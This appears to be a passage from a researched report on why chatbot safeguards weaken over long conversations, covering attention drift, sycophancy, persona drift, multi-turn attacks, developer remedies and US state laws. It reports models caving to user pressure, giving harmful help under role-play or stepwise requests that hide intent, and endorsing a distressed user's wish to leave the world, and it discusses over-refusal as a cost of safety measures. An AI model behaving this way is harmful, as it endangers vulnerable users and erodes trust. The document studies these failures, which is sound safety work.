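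Real models don't spread their attention so evenly. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a chatbot their own system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight turns. They wrote 100 system prompts, such as an instruction to always answer in French. At each turn, they replaced the simulated user's message with a test question, and a short program scored how well the answer followed the instruction, from 0 to 1. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its system prompt as the conversations went on.

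The researchers then measured attention in a smaller version, Llama 2 7B. The share of attention going to the system prompt stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Simple dilution would have produced a smooth fall. They suggest that the user's messages cause the drops by introducing text unlike the system prompt, and give a geometric argument for this in a simplified model.

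A proposed fix, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with *k* between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model followed its instructions better but did worse on a general-knowledge test. When split-softmax and repeating the system prompt lowered scores on that test by similar amounts, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repeating the prompt worked better later.

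Li and colleagues found that attention to the system prompt and obedience to it fell together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. Fading attention to the system prompt also can't account for every safety failure, because Claude Fable 5.1 failed in many self-harm conversations that had no system prompt. Safety training is stored in the model's weights rather than in the input, but a user's early message about despair is part of the input and could lose influence in the same way as a system prompt.

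A model's replies may change as a conversation grows because the model attends less to the early text. This explanation would be doubtful if the model kept following the early text even as its attention to it fell, or if restoring that attention didn't make the model follow the text again.

### The conversation as a set of examples

Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in their input, without further training. If someone has asked for reassurance twenty times in a conversation and received it each time, the model has twenty examples in its input of giving reassurance when asked.

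Text that a model didn't write can also change its replies, an effect that overlaps with its tendency to stay consistent with what it has already said. When two chatbots talked to each other, Li and colleagues found that the one under test gradually began to follow the other's instructions, though it had seen only the messages the other wrote while following them. Consistency with its own replies can't explain how this began.

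A tester could separate the two explanations by showing a model the same bad replies twice, labelled once as its own and once as a different assistant's. If the model's next reply got worse only when the bad replies were labelled as its own, imitation of examples would be the wrong explanation. If imitation is the right explanation, a long conversation that has gone well should make the model safer, because good replies are examples too.

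### Repeated pressure from the user

Sycophancy may also build up over a conversation. After a user rejects an answer five times, the input contains many reasons to change the answer, and a model that tends to agree may eventually change it.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) studied conversations in which the user suggests a wrong answer or fails to correct the model's mistake. In most cases, performance fell steadily as bad content accumulated. To counter this, the researchers added artificial errors to the conversations used in reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and correct ones are rewarded. Models trained this way did 43–60% better than models given the same training without the errors. The tasks included reasoning problems and open-ended writing, so the result doesn't show whether pressure from users also makes models less likely to refuse requests.

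Some evidence about refusals counts against pressure as an explanation. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, objecting to a refusal worked less well than giving a reason, and the models Salmani and Lewis tested kept getting worse even as the simulated user became milder. Pressure may still have mattered in Salmani and Lewis's tests, since the earlier messages remained in the input.

The explanation would be wrong if a user who objected ten times in one chat had no more success than one who sent the same request in ten new chats.

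### Moving away from the assistant character

A model that has only learned to continue text can write as almost any character. Developers then train it to write as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

Researchers had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, poet and ghost. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over all the roles from the ordinary assistant's average. The difference is a direction, *v*, which they call the Assistant Axis. For a reply with activations *h*, the dot product *h* · *v* measures how assistant-like the model's internal state is.

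Simulated users then had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when the conversation was about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was the same for all three models tested and for each of the three models that played the user.

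To test whether this movement matters for safety, the researchers gave models a role and an unrelated question, then a harmful request. The less assistant-like a model was internally during its first reply, the more often its second reply was harmful. The correlation was 0.39–0.52, which accounts for only 15–27% of the variation. The role itself also mattered. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

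The content of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, so much of what Lu and colleagues call "persona drift" may be a response to that message rather than an effect of the earlier conversation. For example, a therapy conversation may move a model away from the assistant character mainly because the user's messages become more emotional. A tester could check this by sending one of the late messages in a new chat. If the model's position on the axis were the same, the earlier conversation would have contributed little.

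The movement is also reversible. In one conversation, Qwen took on a criminal's role and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

The researchers' fix, activation capping, sets a minimum value τ for *h* · *v*. When the value falls below τ, the software adds (τ − *h* · *v*)*v* to the activations, which raises the value to τ if *v* has length 1. Otherwise it leaves the activations unchanged. With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Without capping, the three models had given harmful replies to 65–89% of these attacks, so a reduction of that size would still leave harmful replies to roughly a quarter to a third of them.

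Capping also changed the replies in replayed emotional conversations. Llama originally endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping its reply identified signs of serious distress. These are individual cases with simulated users. Lu and colleagues didn't test any frontier models or models that reason before answering, so it is unknown how far large commercial assistants move along such an axis.

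### Short conversations in safety training

A model trained to be safe mostly on single requests may not have learned to behave the same way fifty turns into a conversation. Li and colleagues blamed instruction drift on this mismatch in 2024, and Salmani and Lewis make a similar argument about safety, but neither group measured it.

The mismatch could also underlie several of the other explanations. If the training data rarely includes a bad reply followed by a correction, a model may be more likely to stay consistent with a bad reply. The improvements in *Pigeonholing* fit this idea, because they came from training on conversations that contained errors.

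To test properly whether short training examples make a model less safe in long conversations, researchers would give two copies of the model the same amount of safety training, one with short conversations and the other with long ones. If both copies then became equally less safe as conversations grew, the length of the training examples wouldn't be the cause. Outsiders can't run this test on commercial assistants, and because they don't know what conversations the developers used for training, they can't tell how much those differ in length from real ones.

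### Risk spread over several messages

Sometimes the model hasn't changed. Each message looks harmless on its own, and the danger appears only when someone reads them together, as in the *DailySafe* test, where a user had used a cutting board for raw chicken.

This explanation applies only when a grader who sees each message separately would find nothing wrong with any of them. It can't be the main reason for the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured, because their conversations opened with a harmful request.

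Some commercial models' replies change as a conversation grows. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5-mini gave harmful help only when the user pursued the aim in steps, and the steps also hid the user's purpose. The number of turns may matter little, since putting all the messages into one made little difference for most models in *DailySafe*.

### Decline, plateau or sudden switch

The explanations predict different patterns over a conversation. They also differ on whether neutral talk, such as an hour discussing recipes, should make a model less safe.

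| Explanation | Expected pattern | Does neutral talk alone do harm? | Status for large commercial models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency with earlier replies | A sudden drop after the first bad reply, which then persists | No | Some support, mainly for sycophancy |
| Early instructions lose influence | A steep decline, then a slower one | Yes | Conjecture |
| Conversation as examples | A decline as bad examples accumulate, then a plateau | No | Conjecture |
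| Repeated pressure | A steady decline while the pressure lasts | No | Conjecture for refusals |
| Moving away from the assistant character | Rises and falls with the subject, with a plateau if the subject stays the same | No | Conjecture |
| Short conversations in safety training | A decline beyond the lengths used in training | Yes | Conjecture |
| Risk spread over messages | A sudden failure when the last piece arrives | No | Some support in short conversations |

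Average scores can hide these patterns. If each conversation switches suddenly from safe to unsafe replies, but at a different turn, the share of safe replies across all conversations will decline smoothly. The gradual decline that Salmani and Lewis measured is therefore compatible with sudden switches in individual conversations.

The little evidence on neutral talk doesn't support the two explanations that predict it does harm. In experiments by Neergaard and colleagues, small models answered factual questions more accurately after long stretches of procedural filler. The commercial models Jordan tested refused more often after a neutral question. Neither study tested dangerous requests after a long neutral conversation.

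The main evidence for a plateau comes from Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*. At each turn, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to possible next tokens with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. If *q*ₜ(*y*) is the model's probability for token *y* at turn *t*, and *p*ₜ(*y*) is the reference model's, the divergence is

*D*ₜ = Σ *q*ₜ(*y*) log(*q*ₜ(*y*) / *p*ₜ(*y*))

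which is zero when the two agree completely. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 7B. In one task, the models had to keep to a strict format over eight turns while the user asked for changes that conflicted with it. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline.

The divergence fluctuated around a level that differed between models and didn't keep growing. To estimate this level, the researchers fitted the equation

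*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise

If *b* is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, so the process settles around −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, that level was 20.4. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it to 17.6. Reminders also raised the three models' quality scores by 0.2–0.6 points on a five-point scale.

A negative *b* shows that divergence didn't keep growing in these conversations, but not that something actively reduced it. Any series that varies randomly around a fixed average will produce a negative *b*, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. GPT-4.1 also received the same conversation history, so *D*ₜ wouldn't reflect a change that occurred in the same way in both models.

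Dongre and colleagues distinguish between the drift they measured and a departure from a model's intended values, so a plateau in their tests doesn't imply that safety also levels off. Their conversations may also have been too short to show a slow decline. The models Salmani and Lewis tested lost an average of 19 percentage points between the sixth and fifty-first replies, or about 0.4 points per exchange, which would be hard to notice over eight or ten turns.

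### A formula for sudden switches

On 8 October 2026, Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, published a formula in the journal *Patterns* for predicting when a chatbot's replies will turn bad, according to Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system*. Townsend (2026) reported on the formula that month in *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad*.

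Johnson and Huo first derived a formula for a single attention head in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). They extended it to whole models and tested it on six in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), then added a seventh in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026). Press coverage seems to draw on the larger test, since Российская газета's *Созданная учеными формула ловит момент, когда ИИ начинает давать сомнительные ответы* (2026) gives the same result of 18 correct predictions out of 19 on seven models.

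The formula uses three vectors, or lists of numbers, taken from the model's activations. **C** represents the conversation so far, **B** represents good content, and **D** represents bad content. The dot product of two vectors is larger when they point in similar directions. The formula predicts that the model will produce *n*\* pieces of good content before it switches to bad content:

*n*\* = [**C** · (**D** − **B**)] / [**B** · (**B** − **D**)] × exp(**B** · (**C** − **B**))

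If **C** has a larger dot product with **D** than with **B**, the model switches immediately. Otherwise it starts with good content, and each piece of good content pulls the conversation further towards **B**. If **B** · **D** is larger than **B** · **B**, each piece strengthens the pull towards **D** more than the pull towards **B**, so the model eventually switches. If **B** · **D** is smaller, the model never switches. Here are some invented values, with **B** · **B** = 0.6 and **C** · **B** = 0.5 throughout.

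| **C** · **D** | **B** · **D** | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | Switch after 4 pieces of good content |
| 0.45 | 0.65 | Switch after 1 piece |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | Immediate switch |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | No switch |

From the first row to the third, the conversation gets closer to the bad content and the switch comes sooner. Johnson and Huo propose recalculating this at every turn as a warning signal, and suggest that adding content that points away from **D** could delay or prevent the switch.

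The derivation assumes one attention head can stand in for the whole network, and a single average can represent all the good or bad content on a subject. Johnson and Huo calculated each average from six phrases. The basic formula also assumes that the model nearly always picks the likeliest continuation. Using the formula requires defining good and bad content in advance and having access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for commercial assistants.

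The seven models were two versions of GPT-2, three of Pythia and two of OPT. Six have between 124 million and 410 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest, Pythia-12B, has 12 billion. None is a chat assistant with safety training. Each model got three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, and the formula predicted whether bad content would come immediately or later. It was right in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 after the researchers excluded two that were too close to call.

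In the six-model test, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but someone who always predicted an immediate switch would have been right in 13, because bad content usually came immediately. The test also used single questions, and *n*\* counts pieces of content within a reply, not turns of conversation. The test therefore provides little evidence that the formula can predict when a long conversation will go wrong.

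Johnson and Huo tested their theory on 207,443 chatbot messages from the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues had collected. They couldn't calculate the vectors for these chats, so they used each message's existing labels to test three general predictions. A larger share of bad content earlier in the conversation multiplied the odds of a bad reply by 4.7, and a bad user message immediately before the reply multiplied them by 2.7. The number of earlier messages made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.17).

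Johnson and Huo conclude that the content of a conversation matters but its length doesn't. This finding also fits the explanations based on consistency and examples, so it doesn't favor their formula over those explanations. It also doesn't rule out an effect of length, because their analysis held the share of earlier bad content constant. If long conversations make a first bad reply more likely, and that reply leads to others, much of the effect of length would be counted as an effect of bad content.

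## What is done to keep safeguards working in long conversations

Developers can retrain the model, change the text it is given, or add features to the product around it. The drawbacks of a remedy depend largely on what triggers it. One applied to every long conversation affects many people who don't need it, while one triggered by signs of distress misses some people who do and wrongly flags others.

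| Remedy | Trigger | What it changes | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety training | None, always active | The model | Over-refusal |
| System prompt | None, always active | The start of the input | Over-refusal |
| Reminder | A long chat | The latest part of the input | A colder tone |
| Safety summary | Signs of serious risk in an earlier chat | The input in a later chat | Privacy, and errors that follow the user |
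| Routing | Signs of acute distress | Which model replies | Delay, and loss of the model the user chose |
| Crisis banner or parental alert | Signs of suicide or self-harm | What the user or parent sees | False alarms and privacy |
| Break prompt | Time spent | What the user sees | Interruption |
| Ending the chat | Persistent abuse, or a time limit | Whether the user can continue | May cut off someone who needs help |

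### Training and system prompts

If models become less safe in long conversations because their safety training used short ones, developers should train them on longer ones. In May 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's training so that the model would recognise warning signs that emerge over a conversation, but it didn't say how long the training conversations were.

A fair test of such training needs conversations that differ from those used in it. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against simulated attackers that it had kept out of training and that behaved quite differently from the training attackers. Astra withstood them better than earlier models did, so it had probably learned more than how to spot particular attackers. But a model that resists attackers may still repeatedly reassure a user with OCD, because that user isn't attacking it.

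Training a model to be more careful can also make it refuse more harmless requests, so OpenAI measures both safety and unnecessary refusals. It found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors, refused fewer legitimate requests, and was less likely to add judgmental caveats.

A system prompt is much easier to change than a model. With the claude.ai prompt, Fable 5.1's score on self-harm conversations rose from 60% to 94%. But that prompt applies only on Anthropic's own site and app, since outside developers write their own system prompts. It also sits at the start of the input, where it may lose influence as the chat grows.

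### Reminders inserted as a chat grows

Repeating instructions later in a chat is meant to solve that last problem. In experiments by Li and colleagues and by Dongre and colleagues, repeated instructions or goal reminders brought models partly back to their intended behaviour, but neither group tested safety.

Once a chat has become long, Anthropic adds instructions called a "long conversation reminder" to Claude's input. In versions that users have shared online, the instructions are to avoid encouraging self-destructive behaviour, not to open with praise, and to leave out emojis unless the user asks for them. These instructions are sensible for a conversation like Allan Brooks's, but they can make Claude suddenly less friendly towards someone who has spent three hours editing a novel with it.

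Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, complains that the reminder turns Claude from a collaborator into a "hostile critic". He objects even more to its visibility, which lets users "watch themselves being watched", and argues that such safety mechanisms should be hidden. Hiding the reminder would spare users that feeling, but it wouldn't make the replies warmer, and users couldn't tell why the tone had changed. The better fix is to make the reminder depend on the conversation's content as well as its length.

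Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered this criticism publicly, but an employee did respond to a related one. In 2026, users reported that Claude kept telling them to go to bed, sometimes in the morning. Anthropic's Sam McAllister called this "a bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models (Noqta, 2026). Noqta attributes the habit to wellbeing instructions in the system prompt combined with the reminder. Fortune (2026) reported another possible explanation, that Claude starts to wrap up when its input nears the maximum length, and added that only further research by Anthropic could settle the cause. A tester with access to the system could check Noqta's explanation by rerunning the same long chats without the reminder and counting how often Claude still mentions sleep.

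Reminders can also depend on what the conversation contains. Zhu and colleagues, who built the SafeMT dialogues, trained a small "moderator" model to infer the user's aim and the type of risk from the conversation so far. Software then adds the suspected aim and the matching safety rules to the main model's system prompt. In tests with several open-weight models, this reduced unsafe replies in multi-turn dialogues more than existing safety classifiers did. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models can fail to apply their safety rules during a dialogue but follow them again when the prompt restates them.

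The moderator's training and test dialogues came from the same collection and covered the same 17 types of scenario and four ways of getting around a model's rules, so the moderator may do worse on unfamiliar conversations. Every dialogue in the collection has a harmful request behind it, so the test doesn't measure how often the moderator would suspect a harmful aim in an innocent chat. That suspicion could make the main model's replies cold or unhelpful.

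### Safety summaries and the May 2026 results

Starting a new chat removes earlier bad replies that might lead to more, but it also removes warning signs, such as the mention of despair in the painkiller example. OpenAI's remedy is the safety summary, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

A safety summary is a short factual note about earlier signs of risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes it, and ChatGPT can use it in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much history to consider and how long it should matter. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use the notes carefully, for example by withholding details or calming the situation.

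The company tested the updates on difficult conversations in which the risk became clearer over time. It reported that the model gave the intended safe reply more often after the updates.

| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible starting rate if the gain is relative | Highest possible starting rate if the gain is in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
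| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

The figures for several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. If a 50% gain means a relative increase in safe replies, their share could have risen from 60% to 90%, leaving one failure in ten, or from 40% to 60%, leaving four in ten.

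The last two columns follow from the fact that no rate can exceed 100%. On either reading, ChatGPT before the update failed to give the intended reply in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that its models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. Both results can be correct because the 95% figure didn't cover every kind of long conversation about self-harm. The October test involved requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, while the May test also required the model to account for an earlier message that changed the meaning of a later one.

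OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the new training. It could have done so by running the updated model on the same conversations without the summaries.

The company also had the summaries graded more than 4,000 times. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could come from small slips in most summaries (about two-thirds of the grades being 4s and the rest 5s) or from serious errors in a few (about one in six grades being a 1 and the rest 5s). The difference matters because an error in a summary can affect later chats. For example, if a summary mistakenly recorded that a novelist, rather than their character, was suicidal, ChatGPT could treat the novelist's questions as a crisis the next day, and the novelist would be unable to tell why.

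In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring for most people, but it is weak evidence about the few who have an inaccurate note, since even a strong dislike among them would barely affect the average.

### GPT-6 Astra and hidden intent

OpenAI ran a related test on Astra in September 2026, using challenging conversations about self-harm and violence. Usually no single message reveals harmful intent, but the whole conversation can.

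OpenAI ran these tests on Astra alone and then with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. The first run shows how well the model does with only the current conversation, and the difference between the runs shows how much the added information helps. This design is better than the one behind the May figures, which combine the effects of several changes. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on every set.

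A model given a note about earlier risk doesn't have to infer that risk from faint hints, but it still has to decide whether the current request is connected to it. Someone who talked about self-harm last week may now be asking about medication for their dog, so an ideal test would include harmless requests with the same note attached. If Astra refused many of those, some of its extra safety would come from refusing users because of their earlier messages.

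OpenAI is extending the general idea beyond mental health. In May it said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. By the time it released Astra, OpenAI had improved how its safeguards against cyberattacks handle context from multiple conversations.

### Sending the conversation to another model

Routing lets a developer use a more careful model for a sensitive part of a conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI planned to send chats with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. It said its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist manipulation better.

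A month later the plan had changed. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), to provide help faster, the router would send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic mode or a model without extended reasoning. Speed has some safety value because a person in crisis may not wait a minute for a model to respond.

After routing, the new model continues a conversation whose earlier replies came from another model, as in a prefill test. A developer should therefore choose the new model for how well it recovers from another model's mistakes. Its scores on conversations it handled from the beginning could be misleading. The switch can also be unpleasant for users, because someone who has confided in one model for weeks may notice that the replies sound different just when they are most vulnerable.

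The router also affects how well test scores describe the product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that the company tests safety at the lowest reasoning setting its models have in ChatGPT, because this covers the vast majority of use. Users in the worst conversations may get safer replies than the scores suggest, but only if the router detects their distress and sends those conversations elsewhere.

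### Banners, alerts and false alarms

A crisis banner shows a hotline beside the conversation without changing the model's reply. It can help even when the model has drifted, provided that the classifier that triggers it still works, but it doesn't make a harmful reply any safer. The model can also help when the classifier fails. In the mental-health app Ash, the conversational model gave crisis resources in nearly all the known cases that the classifier missed.

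A parental alert goes further because it involves someone outside the conversation. OpenAI doesn't normally let parents read a teenager's chats. When its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, it may notify the parents and share only what they need to protect the child. The reviewers should reduce false alarms, but they have to read very private messages to do so.

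Serious cases are so rare that most flags can be false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a detector caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 4,990 by mistake among a million users, so nearly four in five flags would be false alarms.

It makes sense to show a banner on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before alerting parents. An unnecessary banner is a small annoyance, so showing four of them to reach one person at risk seems worthwhile. Four mistaken calls to parents for each correct one could do real harm, particularly if the teenager then stops confiding in anyone.

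OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra explains that the model can also refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, including requests for information with both harmless and harmful uses. A security researcher flagged by mistake might get worse answers than a colleague who sent the same question. Age estimates create a similar problem. When OpenAI isn't confident that someone is an adult, it gives them the more restricted under-18 version, and an adult has to prove their age to leave it.

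### Breaks and ending the chat

ChatGPT sometimes prompts users to take a break, though Common Sense Media's testers rarely saw these prompts. A break may help someone who has been writing all night, but it doesn't shorten the model's input, because the chat still includes every earlier message and reply when the user returns to it. To test whether break prompts help, a developer could show them to a random half of users with long sessions, then compare how soon people in each group stop and what they write when they return.

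The most drastic remedy is to end the chat. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude Opus models the ability to end conversations in extreme cases of persistent abuse, mainly as a precaution in case the models have interests that matter. It told Claude not to use this ability when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Users can open a new chat after Claude ends one.

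Developers have good reason to hesitate over whether a model should end conversations about self-harm. Ending one may cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to that night, but if the conversation continues, the model may write something dangerous. The Raines allege that OpenAI told its model not to end such conversations. As a compromise, the assistant could stop discussing the dangerous subject but keep offering to help the user reach a person.

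### Laws that act on session length

Several American states now require companies to interrupt or limit long sessions. These laws apply to companion chatbots, but their definitions may cover general assistants too.

| Law | In force | Whom the rule covers | Rule for long sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | November 2025 | All users of an "AI companion" | A notice at the start and at least every three hours that the user isn't communicating with a human |
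| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours, a reminder to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors | A notice and a break reminder every three hours |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | All users, with a stricter rule for minors | A notice every three hours, or every hour for minors |
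| California SB 1119 | July 2027 | Minors, or everyone if the company doesn't establish age | By default, one hour per session and two hours per day |

New York's law on AI companions (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, 2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a personal dialogue. It excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, or face penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

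California's definition is wider. *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), as published by LegiScan, covers any system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. *The Rest of the West*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that such a definition depends on what a system can do, so it could include tutoring tools and general-purpose chatbots. SB 243 requires a crisis protocol for all users but break reminders only for known minors, so a company wouldn't have to show reminders to an adult in Allan Brooks's position.

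The three-hour rule is also vague. FPF notes that SB 243 doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so it isn't clear whether a few minutes away from the screen restarts the clock. Oregon's law comes closer to dealing with escalation by requiring the company to offer "additional intervention" if a user keeps expressing distress, though it doesn't define that term either. Washington's crisis rules also cover eating disorders, and FPF warns that companies may respond by restricting ordinary nutrition advice.

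California went much further with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Its sponsors presented it as a response to "the risk of prolonged chatbot interactions by children" (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, press release, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

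The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets only a parent change the time limits. It also requires memory between conversations to be off by default, except for information needed to keep the child safe. Safety summaries seem to fit this exception. For users aged 16 and over, a company may leave memory on only if it has effective protection against "degradation" of its safety measures. The law gives "limits on multiturn conversations" as an example, so California's legislators have accepted that safeguards can weaken as conversations accumulate.

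The time limits don't address that weakening well. At one or two minutes per turn, an hour allows 30 to 60 turns, but most of the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured came within six replies. A teenager can also return to the same chat the next day. The law also doesn't specify what should happen when a child reaches the limit during a crisis, although the company must still refer the child to a crisis service.

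When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. After sending such a notice, it must keep the account and the relevant conversations for at least three years. These records could help a family find out what happened, but they are also among the most sensitive a company could hold about a child.

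SB 1119 may briefly leave minors in California with less protection. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the break reminder, and gives no separate date for the deletion. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the deletion would probably come six months before the new limits apply on 1 July 2027. Unless legislators correct this, no California law will require break reminders during those six months.

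Neither California law nor New York's requires a multi-turn test. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how many crisis referrals they issued, but that count leaves out conversations where they failed to issue one that was needed. SB 1119 requires a company to assess the risks to children, summarise its test results and describe its methods before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. A company that used only public benchmarks must explain why. Larger companies also need an independent audit by 2029, which must document how they tested their protective measures. But the law doesn't specify how long test conversations must be, so a company could use only single-turn tests to assess a chatbot that teenagers use for an hour at a time.
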